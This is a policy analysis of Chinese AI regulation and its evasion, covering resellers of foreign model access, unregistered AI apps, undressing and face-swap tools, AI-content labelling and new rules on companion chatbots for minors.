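The ministry acknowledges in its notice that relays are cheap and convenient, fill a gap in the market, and let customers get around network restrictions to reach foreign models. It does not call for a ban. It advises people to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive details from what they submit, and change their access keys regularly. It asks for reports only about relays that steal state secrets or otherwise endanger national security, not about everyone who sells Claude.

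The ministry also pointed to the CAC's campaign against AI misuse, which had begun in April. But Xinhua's September summary of the campaign's results listed its targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and did not mention relays. Four days after the ministry's warning, 新快报's *AI中转站”游走网络灰色地带 使用或存安全风险* (2026) still described relays in its headline as operating in a grey zone.

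### The closures around 1 August

Enforcement then seems to have become harsher, although the evidence is weaker. The fullest account is *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026), from 大纪元, the Chinese edition of the Epoch Times. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, founded the newspaper, which is as hostile to the Communist Party as its sister outlet NTD. The article relies on screenshots and social media comments.

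In one screenshot, a relay's administrator told customers about being summoned and punished by Hangzhou police, who had ordered relays without a business licence to be taken down by a deadline. The relay closed that day and promised refunds. In another, a Chongqing company announced that its relay had cut off all foreign models at 11:59 p.m. on 31 July. The company said the reason was the end of a contract with a supplier and did not mention the police. The relay's website was still online when the Epoch Times (大纪元) checked.

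Users on the social media platform Xiaohongshu explained, fairly consistently, that operators attracted police attention once they had enough customers and that most of the relays still working were small. A network engineer told the newspaper that many relays had closed, particularly in Chongqing and Chengdu.

Screenshots are easy to fake, and nothing here proves that the Chongqing company acted under orders. The account is still plausible, because the Hangzhou order, as quoted, depends on the same business licence that Tang Ke's supplier had begun to demand by June, and Qian had written in May that a relay became riskier to run as it grew. Police in at least one city probably questioned operators, and several well-used relays probably stopped selling foreign models within a few days. One commenter's claim that domestic relays no longer offered foreign models at all is much harder to believe,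 given what researchers found later that month.

### What 10,867 and 80,000 count

In September, the American cybersecurity company Team Cymru published a count of relay servers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the total passed 80,000 as the search continued.

The smaller figure is closer to the number of relays live at one time because it covers a short, known period. The larger figure has no stated period and may include servers that shut down before others appeared. The difference between them therefore does not show that the trade grew sevenfold.

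Both figures count servers, not businesses. A single operator can run many servers, and some servers have no paying customers. Qian notes that some programmers have built private relays to keep their data away from strangers. The count could also easily have missed relays with unusual software, because more than 99 percent of the first 10,867 ran one of two programs by the same developer.

The traffic data are more useful for judging whether the closures worked. Team Cymru examined one cluster of 304 relays in the United States. Over eight days in late August, about three weeks after the reported closures, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to these relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. An address is not the same as a person, but clearly more than a few people were still using the relays.

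Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic and sent it 58 times as much data as they received. Markovic reports that this could fit large-scale automated querying, perhaps for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The researchers could not confirm this because they could not read the requests. Ordinary programming might also produce a similar pattern, because coding tools often send long files and receive short edits.

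No hosting company is an obvious control point either. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and the largest provider hosted about 11 percent of them. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies, which can block them, but an operator can rent another server.

### Returned, moved or never stopped

On 2 October The Information reported that six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, were selling access to American models. Outlets that relayed the report give different and imprecise figures for the number of such sellers in China. IANS, drawing on the South Korean newspaper The Chosun, says there are tens of thousands, while 안 gives The Information's estimate as thousands to tens of thousands.

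Some of the sellers in the building were working from offices in the capital two months after the closures, so they were not deeply hidden. One building can't show how common this was, especially since a reporter had good reason to choose one full of sellers.

The trade as a whole never stopped, although individual relays did. Customers of the closed relays probably moved to smaller ones, as the Xiaohongshu comments suggest. Other operators changed what they sold. Tang Ke was turning to authorised models, and another of the magazine's interviewees, who runs a relay from outside China, was moving into video and image tools for makers of short dramas and games. Nobody has shown that any relay that closed in August later reopened. To find out, a researcher would have needed a list of relays from July and would have had to track each relay and its operator through the autumn.

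Relay prices might have shown whether the crackdown removed much of the supply, since the remaining relays could then have charged more. 안's October column still puts relay prices at a tenth of the official price, but it takes that figure from Qian's May article, so it isn't evidence that prices held steady. Falling official prices also make the comparison harder. DeepSeek, for example, had permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent, and Liu expects such cuts to hurt relays that compete only on price, whatever the police do.

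### How much Beijing minded

Qian wrote in May that the Chinese government was "not today especially motivated to curb" developers' access to advanced American models. Matt Sheehan told WIRED in June that Chinese policymakers are fairly relaxed about using American ideas and products, whereas Americans tend to think a product is tainted if it comes from a rival. The Information reported in September that the authorities had largely tolerated Chinese AI companies' use of American models, according to 안. An obvious motive is that Chinese programmers work faster with better tools and Chinese laboratories can learn from the models.

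Sources interviewed by the Epoch Times instead interpret the August closures as an extension of censorship to models that answer forbidden questions. Censorship may be part of the reason, but Beijing is usually willing to cite harmful information as a reason for closing something. The ministry's June notice doesn't mention political content, and the reported Hangzhou order was about business licences.

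Officials seem to have tolerated relays as long as they stayed small, did not obviously commit fraud and did not expose sensitive data. That would explain both the police action and the thriving market better than either indifference or a determined ban. The speed of the closures around 1 August suggests that police can stop a large operator with a Chinese company and address when they want to. They have much less power over someone who runs a relay from abroad, and finding thousands of tiny relays would take more work than the offence may seem to deserve. So part of the trade probably survives because officials permit it and part because they can't easily reach it, though it is impossible to judge from outside how large each part is.

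Chinese authorities appear to be most troubled by data leaving China. On 23 September The Information reported that the CAC had questioned all seven companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, and had then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic alleged that these two had secretly passed their own customers' questions to Claude. According to 안, the material included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites, and data from engineers building a police case-management system. Two weeks earlier the Commerce Ministry had defended distillation as a technique used worldwide. 안 infers that Beijing was content for American capabilities to flow into China but objected to Chinese police data flowing out. CAC officials visited both companies and questioned staff, but had not decided on any punishment at the time of the report.

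## AI products that skip registration

Unlike relays that sell Claude, many AI products could register but reach the public without doing so. Some makers are avoiding the work of registering, while others may not realise the rule covers them.

### From application to approval

The Guangzhou city government's guide describes the procedure for a local start-up that has trained its own chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. The start-up first reports to the provincial cyberspace office and collects a form. It then tests the model, writes up the results, and submits them with its other documents and two kinds of test account, one with the company's extra content filters switched on and one with them off.

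The unfiltered account lets officials see what the model itself produces. In CSET's translation of the national standard, the 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing. A developer who follows the standard therefore can't make a failing model pass by adding a keyword filter. Training the model to refuse anything sensitive won't work either, because it must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says the test includes at least 500 questions of each kind. Developers must also reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful.

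Provincial officials check the documents and run their own safety test. Once the model passes, the CAC in Beijing reviews the documents and does a second technical review. A model that fails there has to be filed again. Bit Wise's lawyers disagreed about the provincial test, but it is part of the procedure at least in Guangdong.

Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that this review takes three to six months. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older algorithm filing takes another two to five months or more, and that generative products need both. A company that completes one before starting the other could wait most of a year, which is a long time for a small company with a product ready to sell.

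The start-up can save time by building on a model that has already passed. It deals only with the provincial office, doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report, and can expect a launch number in two to three months. But it has to leave the model largely unchanged. According to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that advises foreign developers, writing instructions for a listed model may be allowed under the lighter procedure, but changing its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its safety layer probably requires the full one. A company that fine-tunes a listed model on its own customer records could easily misjudge which procedure applies.

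After approval, a company must still report changes to its filed information within ten working days, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese and British systems. If the company switches to another model without reporting it, its old registration number will still look valid to customers. Pi and colleagues also doubt that officials can fully verify the detailed documents they receive.

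### How unregistered products reach users

A wrapper app usually needs an app store, which has become harder to get into. Pi and colleagues found that some stores had removed non-compliant apps and now required an algorithm registration number for new listings. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a separate check of generative AI registration and labelling. A reviewer can check a registration number against the CAC's list fairly quickly, but will find it much harder to tell which model is answering users.

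A website doesn't need an app store's approval. Its operator can attract customers through search results or advertising, and can run several sites at once, as the Nanchuan studio in Chongqing did. Mini-programs fall between websites and apps. They are convenient because they need no separate download, but they depend on a host app such as WeChat, whose owner, Tencent, can switch them off.

Agents that users build on AI platforms are the newest of these routes and the hardest to classify. A user writes instructions for the platform's model, names the result and shares it. The platform has registered the model, but the user has usually registered nothing. The CAC's lighter procedure covers applications and functions that call a listed model through a programming interface "or other means", which could be read to include a shared agent. Making every hobbyist apply would be impractical, so in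 practice the platform has to supervise what its users build.

Some platforms have chosen to withdraw features rather than take the trouble to comply. In July 2026 ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, with 345 million and 166 million monthly users, announced that they would withdraw their agent features. The immediate reason was the new rules on companion chatbots, but the Economic Observer's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026) also describes a more general difficulty: user-built agents are numerous and varied, and users can coax even a simple tool into acting as a companion. Closing the whole feature was the easiest way to reduce the risk.

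### Removals from 2023 to 2026

Apple carried out the first large removal. Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* reports that the company took more than a hundred apps out of its Chinese store on 1 August 2023. One of them, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth among paid apps, so not all of these products were obscure.

Apple removed the apps two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, relying on the earlier rules on synthetic media. 解 and 赵 quote a removal notice to developers, apparently from Apple, stating that their apps were associated with ChatGPT and lacked the necessary permits, including one from the industry ministry. These apps had therefore not skipped the registration that the Interim Measures introduced.

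Unregistered products were a main target of a three-month campaign that regulators began on 30 April 2025. By the end of its first phase in June, the authorities had taken down more than 3,500 AI products, according to Creative Collaboration's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse* (2026). Shanghai's office penalised three applications that had launched without completing the registration procedure, and Zhejiang's office ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not had a security assessment. These four cases are better evidence of evasion than the total, because the offence in each is known.

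In November 2025 Shanghai's regulator told local app stores to take down 54 apps and penalised three websites that had refused to change their practices (MLex, *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown*, 2025). The apps were "noncompliant", a wider category than unregistered, so some may have had a registration number but broken another rule. Penalising the websites after they refused to change fits the graduated penalties in the Interim Measures.

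The first phase of the 2026 campaign was much larger. The CAC's announcement on China.com.cn covers more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, more than 1,300 listings for AI goods, and nine open-source datasets. Wang's German report describes all 14,000 products as removed, but the Chinese text uses a vaguer word, 处置 ("dealt with"). In the national totals, the announcement uses the ordinary word for taking something down (下架) only for the listings and datasets, although elsewhere it uses the same word for a batch of AI apps that Beijing's office removed.

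This difference in wording probably matters. According to the announcement, officials in Zhejiang had companies improve how their systems judged the meaning of text and then retest them frequently. That would make little sense for a product that had gone offline for good. An unknown share of the 14,000 may therefore have stayed online, or come back lawfully after a correction.

The totals also do not show that evasion grew fourfold between 2025 and 2026. The CAC opened a dedicated channel for public complaints in 2026, and Beijing's office combined platforms' own checks with routine inspections, automated screening and tips, which may have uncovered more cases. Agents could also inflate the count, since a single platform may host thousands.

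### Few documented returns

There is very little public evidence that AI apps return under another name or developer after a Chinese app store removes them for lack of registration, and there seems to be no well-documented case.

The clearest case of an app returning after removal is Spark, a chatbot app from the large Chinese company iFlytek. Apple removed it along with other apps in August 2023, a month after its much-publicized launch. It returned openly the next morning, under its own name, and iFlytek told investors that the app had gone through an update. This one-day interruption gives no reason to suspect evasion.

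Developers have a technique for bringing an app back under a different name. The Economic Observer describes Chinese teams that build sets of near-identical companion apps under different names, known as 马甲包 ("vest packages"). Each additional copy costs little, and an app with 100,000 daily users can earn several million yuan a year. But these teams sell overseas, and most of the products contain material that Chinese rules forbid. Doing the same in a Chinese app store would be harder. The algorithm filing alone requires a business licence and the identity documents of the company's legal representative, so a developer that needs a new filing number also needs a company to file under.

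The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that relisting is rare, because a successful disguise is hard to spot and nobody appears to have tracked the apps that Apple removed. Records from Qimai, the Chinese analytics service that logged those removals, would be a sensible starting point for tracking them. So far, the evidence that removed services soon return is much stronger for the resale of foreign models, where sellers were still trading after each crackdown, than for the app stores.

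### Apple's accidental launch

In March 2026, Apple briefly offered Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for writing, translation and photo editing, on iPhones across mainland China without approval. Some users downloaded it before Apple withdrew it, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*.

The release was almost certainly a mistake. Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple, pointed out that the company would not launch the features in such an important market without an announcement, or in the middle of the night. The released version also relied on Google's reverse image search, which the Great Firewall blocks. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, warned that even a brief, unintended release could count as providing an unregistered service and expose Apple to penalties.

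Apple had been trying to comply for more than a year. In February 2025 it agreed to use Alibaba's Qwen model in China, with a filter that screens content in real time. The CAC approved Apple Intelligence on 15 July 2026, listing it among seven AI services that run on phones, as reported in Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). The accident four months earlier did not prevent approval.

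The features had still not reached mainland China in mid-October, according to *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026). The next day, China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported that Tim Cook had publicly confirmed the approval.

About 17 months passed between Apple's deal with Alibaba and the listing, far more than the three to six months the consultancy estimated. Apple presumably spent some of that time building the product, although Gurman reported that it had been technically ready for months. During the accidental launch, no regulator blocked the features from reaching customers' phones. Apple had kept them switched off, and then withdrew them, because it wanted to keep selling phones in China.

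### Why the totals give no compliance rate

The number of registered products has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert recorded the totals for the end of 2024, and Creative Collaboration gives the March 2025 figure. The June and August figures are from two Yicai articles, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest figure is from the CAC's November notice.

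| Date | Full filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Dividing the 988 full filings of June 2026 by the 14,000 products in the campaign does not give a meaningful compliance rate for AI products, and neither does adding the 598 local registrations to the filings first.

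The two groups overlap. The campaign covered several offences, so a registered chatbot with poor labels could be among the 14,000. The units also differ, since one listed model may support hundreds of agents, each of which could count separately in the campaign. Neither group includes the unregistered products that inspectors missed, which a compliance rate would have to include.

The registration totals don't show how many services are still live either. Each new total equals the previous one plus the latest additions, so the CAC does not appear to subtract products that have closed. Closures are common. *AI这一年，倒下的APP们* (象先志, 2026) cites a count of at least 25 Chinese AI apps that shut down, left the app stores or stopped receiving updates in 2025. One of them, the chat app Maopaoya, had more than six million downloads.

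A slightly better comparison uses the older algorithm register, which held 5,822 entries in November 2025. Pi and colleagues classed 67.3 percent of them, about 3,900, as generative services offered directly to users. Seven months later, full filings and local registrations together totaled only 1,586. Thousands of products had apparently entered the algorithm register, which is easier, without completing a full filing or local registration.

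This gap suggests that a fair number of the products without full registration belong to companies that the CAC already knows about and could question. It is not a count of evaders, because some companies were still in the queue, some had probably abandoned their products, and a single service can have several algorithms. It also leaves out everyone who never filed anything.

### Whether registration is drawing firms in

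The rising totals also support a more favourable view, that the rules are gradually bringing a young industry under supervision and unregistered products are mostly latecomers. Pi and colleagues do not judge how effective the register is, but several of their findings support this view. The 5,822 entries came from 3,787 organisations, and 76 percent of these had registered only one algorithm, so the system reaches well beyond a few famous companies. Some local governments also pay firms to register, with Shenzhen offering up to 1 million yuan (about 140,000 dollars) for each algorithm.

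The most recent figures are the strongest evidence for this view. Full filings rose only slightly in 2026, from 120 in May and June to 124 in July and August and 133 in September and October. Over the same periods, local registrations rose from 68 to 133 and then 224. Local registrations cover products built on someone else's model, which probably include most wrapper apps. The increase in these registrations came just after the first phase of the campaign and Huawei's new check, as one would expect if the threat of removal had persuaded small developers to register.

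Other explanations are possible. More companies may have been building on listed models, in which case unregistered products could have multiplied just as fast. Registration may also have become easier after the head of the CAC promised in August 2024 to streamline it and reduce its cost to companies. A firm that registers to get a subsidy might never have considered evading the rule.

Still, the favourable view is probably right about companies that need an app store, a subsidy or a recognisable brand, because they have strong reasons to register, and those reasons grew in 2026. The view is much less convincing for anonymous websites, whose operators gain little from a registration number and can abandon a site when officials find it. If the store checks are working, later campaigns should find fewer unregistered apps but no fewer unregistered websites. Anyone could check this only if the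 CAC published its results by type of product and offence.

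## Face-swapping tools, undressing tools and unlabelled AI content

The CAC's campaigns against unregistered products have also targeted the images, voices and videos that people make with AI. One of the two main rules forbids sexual or deceptive images of real people made without their consent, and therefore the tools built to make them. The other requires labels on AI-generated content. A few surviving tools can defeat the ban, whereas labelling works only if most users, AI companies and platforms comply.

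### From a viral video to a consent rule

Both rules grew out of face-swapping. In February 2019 an internet user known as Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which one famous actress's face replaced another's. The clip went viral, and within two days the user withdrew it and apologised. By April, according to Sheehan, a subcommittee of the national legislature had announced a change to the civil code that banned the use of technology to fabricate a person's likeness.

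In August 2019 a new face-swapping app became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store within days, and the press began to worry about privacy and misinformation. The CAC issued rules on online audio and video that November. The rules banned fake news made with deep learning and required a conspicuous label on false footage. Sheehan thinks the CAC wrote them in a hurry, because they didn't make clear which applications they covered or what a proper label looked like.

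The 2022 rules on synthetic media were more precise. They require providers of tools that edit faces or voices to carry out a security assessment and to remind users to get the consent of the person whose face or voice they edit. Face-swapping is therefore legal in China under certain conditions. Undressing tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, have no comparable lawful use, and a Chinese court has convicted someone of dealing in obscene material for selling such pictures.

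Officials can remove any undressing tool they find, but a face or voice tool may have honest customers. The China Media Project describes a voice-cloning and lip-synching mini-program whose makers promote it to busy livestream sellers. One user showed that it could convincingly imitate a passer-by from less than two minutes of material. To police such a product properly, someone would have to check whether the person in each recording had consented.

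### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Undressing tools and unauthorised cloning were among the targets of the CAC's 2025 campaign. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* notes that the campaign's first phase dealt with illegal applications, labelling and platforms' ability to detect AI content. The CAC also wanted platforms to remove tutorials on using the tools. By 20 June, the authorities had dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products, removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and closed over 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

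Shanghai seems to account for most of these takedowns. About a week earlier, TechNode (2025) reported that the city's campaign had taken down about 2,700 AI agents and more than 820,000 posts. If the two counts used the same categories, Shanghai accounted for roughly three-quarters of the products and 85 percent of the content. The most likely explanation is that several national platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, have their headquarters there, so posts from all over China count toward Shanghai's total.

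The Shanghai figures also suggest most of the 3,500 products were agents hosted on large platforms, which can delete them in bulk. The total is therefore weak evidence about undressing software that people download and keep. According to the China Media Project, Tencent did report taking down undressing apps during the campaign, but did not say how many.

The 2026 campaign was broader. The targets listed on gov.cn, the central government's website, ranged from disinformation to "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or distorted versions of classic stories. The second phase concentrated on content and impersonation. In its September statement, the CAC gave totals of 5.61 million pieces of content, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps for the second phase alone. These totals exclude the first phase's six million items and 14,000 products, which is why the content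 figure was lower in September than in July.

The CAC published seven groups of cases. In one, accounts on Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok), Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and WeChat used swapped faces and voices to show public figures kissing or dancing suggestively, and made money from the attention. In another, accounts invented disaster scenes or used AI presenters to mislead elderly shoppers. None of the seven groups concerned the sale of an undressing tool, so the 5.61 million figure mainly measures what platforms removed from their own feeds.

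Beijing's office told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material, which suggests that uploaders were altering their material to get past the filters. But neither the CAC nor Xinhua's English report describes a variant or gives a figure for how often removed material comes back. Platforms had also been expanding their libraries of faces, voiceprints and known violations, but these work best against material that moderators have already seen. A fake scene with a different face or background may not match anything in them.

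### Sales on foreign messaging platforms

Regulators have much less power over sellers on foreign services. After the 2025 campaign, the China Media Project found that Chinese-language undressing and face-swapping software was still very easy to get on a foreign messaging platform that the Great Firewall blocks. Chinese users have to get past the firewall to reach the platform, but sales there don't go through any Chinese app store or internet company.

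*普通生活照被生成不雅照，起底“AI脱衣”黑色产业链* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that draws on interviews with Beijing prosecutors, describes the best-documented seller, a defendant surnamed Zhang. From August 2023, Zhang ran groups on a foreign platform that were disguised as technical discussion groups. The first group had 27,000 members, and several thousand people paid for undressing software and lessons. Zhang had adapted a foreign image model that anyone could download, and packaged it so that buyers needed no technical skill.

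Police arrested Zhang in June 2025, after nearly two years of trading. In May 2026 a Beijing court sentenced Zhang to 18 months and fined Zhang 20,000 yuan (about 2,800 dollars). Zhang had made a little over 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 dollars), which seems too little for several thousand sales, since even at Zhang's lowest price it would take only about 1,700 to make that much. Either the figure is what remained after Zhang's costs, or prosecutors could prove only some of the sales.

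Zhang's price rose from just over 60 yuan (8 dollars) in 2023 to 168 yuan (23 dollars) in 2025. Enforcement may have raised the price by making such tools scarcer, but better software or growing demand could also explain the increase. Even 168 yuan, which was less than the price of one month of Claude on Taobao, would have deterred few people who really wanted the software.

People who don't want to run the software can order finished pictures. A technician surnamed Bai advertised on a foreign site and sold almost 7,000 fake nudes to 351 customers over QQ, a Tencent messaging service, for 1.5 yuan (about 20 cents) each. Some customers sent photographs of students, teachers or female colleagues. Bai was sentenced to three years in prison in 2024, twice as long as Zhang later received for equipping thousands of people to make such pictures themselves.

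CCTV's reporter also searched social media in July 2026 and found many detailed tutorials on undressing people in photographs. In the comments, readers asked for the software, and some bloggers shared it or invited them into groups. The CAC had targeted such tutorials in a campaign more than a year earlier. They may have become rarer since then, but nobody has published a count from before and after the campaign.

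### Visible labels and hidden ones

The labelling rule covers far more material, most of it harmless. The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a technical standard, GB 45438-2025. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026) calls it the country's first mandatory national standard on AI. The standard for testing models before registration, by contrast, is only recommended.

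A visible label is text, a graphic or a sound that an ordinary viewer or listener will notice. AI companies must add one if the content could confuse or mislead the public, a condition that the rules do not define clearly. A hidden label is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. It records the provider's name or code, an identification number for the content and the fact that AI produced it. All AI-generated content must carry a hidden label. The standard specifies details such as the size of the visible label and how to write the metadata into each type of file.

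The company whose AI generates the content has to add the labels. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content, and check their labelling documents. Anyone who posts AI content must declare it. Platforms then have to check uploads and add a visible label in three situations:

- The file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated.
- The user declares that it is.
- There is no metadata or declaration, but the platform's own detection system finds signs of AI.

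A video can lack a visible label without breaking the rules. A user, such as an artist who doesn't want a logo across a picture, may ask for a copy without one. The provider can agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months, but the metadata must stay in the file.

Some companies charge for this exemption. Qian reports that one of ByteDance's image and video generators marks the output of free users but not that of paying subscribers. ByteDance's video service for overseas customers leaves the mark off by default, which is lawful because the Chinese rules don't apply to it. If someone uploads one of those videos to a Chinese platform, the duties of the user and the platform apply, but the platform may have little evidence that the video is AI-generated.

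### How a label gets lost

Labels can disappear by accident. A visible label covers only part of the picture, so someone who crops a video to fit a phone screen may cut the label off. Metadata is stored alongside the picture in the file, and software that re-encodes an image may write a new file without it. Reposting often involves re-encoding, and Qian notes that re-uploading to another platform can strip the metadata entirely.

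People also remove labels on purpose, and Qian found paid services that do it. The CAC has acted against some of this trade. But labels are also lost by accident, so a platform can't treat a missing label as evidence of deceit.

When content has no metadata or declaration, platforms rely on human reviewers and on classifiers, programs trained to tell AI content from human work. Qian cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91 percent on images made entirely by AI but only 55 percent on real photographs that AI had partly altered. The lower score is a particular problem because a real photograph with one false detail can mislead people at least as well as an entirely invented scene. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from a model they were not trained on.

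A stricter detector would wrongly flag more human-made posts. Xiaohongshu receives over 9 million posts a day. If nearly all of them were human-made and its detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of those, it would mislabel about 90,000 a day. The actual rate is unknown, but complaints are common. Writers object that platforms have flagged their text as AI-generated, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove they did the work. Qian argues that such mistakes also create demand for ways around detection, even among people who did not use AI.

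The mandatory standard sets no minimum accuracy for detection, and official guidance on this is vague and not binding. A regulator can measure whether a label is the right size, but has no agreed figure for how many unlabelled videos a platform may miss before breaking the rule.

### The evidence on compliance

No known independent audit counts labelled and unlabelled AI posts on Chinese platforms, so the best available evidence comes from spot checks. In February 2026 a ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on Xiaohongshu, and in early June Qian still found many there and on WeChat's video channels. These checks show that unlabelled videos were easy to find months after the labelling rule took effect, despite repeated campaigns, but they don't measure what share of AI videos the platforms missed.

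In February 2026, the CAC reported that it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed over 543,000 posts and other items (TechNode, 2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labelling became mandatory. The offences included invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fabricated incidents. Most of this material would have been illegal even with a label, so the drive is better evidence that officials punish deception than that they punish missing labels on harmless content.

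Qian compares the 960,000 items removed in 2025 with the more than 130 million videos uploaded to the Chinese internet each day, and concludes that the campaign addressed only a tiny part of the problem. The comparison shows the scale of the task, but most of those videos presumably break no rule. The removals should instead be compared with the number of AI posts that required a label, but nobody has published that figure.

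Platforms' internal enforcement can also far exceed the official totals. Xiaohongshu took action against more than 800,000 accounts run by AI between January and April 2026, along with nearly 150,000 fake AI-generated posts. Its account figure is about 16 times the CAC's national total for the second phase of its campaign. The categories differ, so Xiaohongshu was not necessarily stricter than the state, but it had its own reason to act. It sells itself as a place where people meet other people, and automated accounts threaten that. Platforms that earn money from any kind of traffic have less reason to search for such accounts.

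Researchers have measured how much AI content goes unlabelled outside China. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics examined popular search results on TikTok and Instagram in June 2025. On TikTok, 58 percent of the AI content in one sample and 41 percent in a second had no label. On Instagram, 10 of 13 AI posts had none. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a review of research on labelling in Europe, reports that a later audit of TikTok accounts run by AI agents found labels on fewer than half of their posts.

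The TikTok results offer a rough benchmark for Douyin, since ByteDance owns both platforms. If a similar audit of Douyin found labels on about half of AI posts, there would be little sign that China's mandatory rule had achieved more than TikTok's own policy. A result of 90 percent would be impressive. The TikTok audit also suggests that labels are most likely to be missing from posts that mix real and synthetic images. Only 17 percent of these had labels, compared with 53 percent of posts made entirely by AI. The researchers found just one label that TikTok itself had added, so nearly all the labelling depended on creators.

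### What it takes to defeat each rule

Zhang's customers had downloaded the software, so the arrest did not remove their copies. Each copy can produce fake nudes in seconds or minutes. In March 2026 a gang in Nanyang, Henan province, mailed fake sexual photographs to bank employees around the country and demanded money. Police and postal workers intercepted 280 of the letters. Even if the authorities had already shut down nine out of ten sellers, the gang could have bought the software from the tenth.

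Enforcement against sellers can still be worthwhile. Many people who would try an undressing app from an ordinary app store won't bypass the Great Firewall and join a paid group to get one, and fewer users probably means fewer victims. Sellers who live in China can also go to prison even if they advertise abroad. But the number of tools removed is a poor measure of success. The number of victims would be better, and prosecutors or police are best placed to estimate it.

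A small group of people selling label removal cannot defeat the labelling rule. If the main Chinese generators label everything they produce and the main platforms preserve the labels, most AI content could carry one even though thousands of people remove theirs. This makes the big companies a useful place to enforce the rule. The loss of metadata when content moves between platforms seems a more important weakness than the trade in removal services, and it may be easier to fix, since a few platforms could agree to read and keep one another's metadata.

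Even a high rate of labelling would do little against the people who most want to deceive, because they have the strongest reason to remove the label. It could even help them if viewers come to assume that unlabelled videos are real. Qian proposes the more modest goal of keeping AI-enabled disinformation low enough to preserve public trust, with campaigns to reduce it when it rises. That goal is sensible, but pursuing it requires measurement. Until someone measures how much AI content on Chinese platforms goes unlabelled, neither the CAC nor its critics can tell whether a campaign has reduced the amount.

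## Companion chatbots and limits for minors

Companion chatbots play a friend, a lover or a relative, often with the same user for months. Since 15 July 2026, China has had specific rules for them, the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic (human-like) AI services, which the CAC and four other bodies issued in April. The rules allow adults to have AI romantic partners but prohibit them for minors. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on whether apps can reliably identify which users are minors.

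Officials worry most about emotional dependence, especially among young people. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 60 percent of whom had used AI. More than 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI.

### What the measures require

The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to offer the public "sustained emotional interaction". They exempt customer service, question answering, office assistants, education and research, unless these also involve such interaction. The boundary is vague because people also confide in general chatbots not designed as companions. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for loose definitions and for not making clear whom they regulate.

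A provider must not make dependence a goal of its service. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, tell anyone who seems dependent that they are talking to an AI, and let users leave as soon as they ask. If a user shows clear signs of suicide, self-harm or serious financial loss, the provider must offer help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. These duties appear in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text.

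The strictest provisions concern minors. Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Providers must offer a minor mode, in which parents can block characters and restrict spending. They must also take "effective measures" to identify minors, but the rules do not define "effective". Users must register and give their age, but the rules do not require an identity card or a face scan.

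A provider must send the provincial CAC office a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has done so. A provider that refuses to correct a fault can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about 28,000 dollars) if someone's life or health has been harmed. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) points out that the measures, unlike the 2023 rules on generative AI, do not mention foreign providers and probably do not apply to them.

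### Softer for adults, stricter for minors

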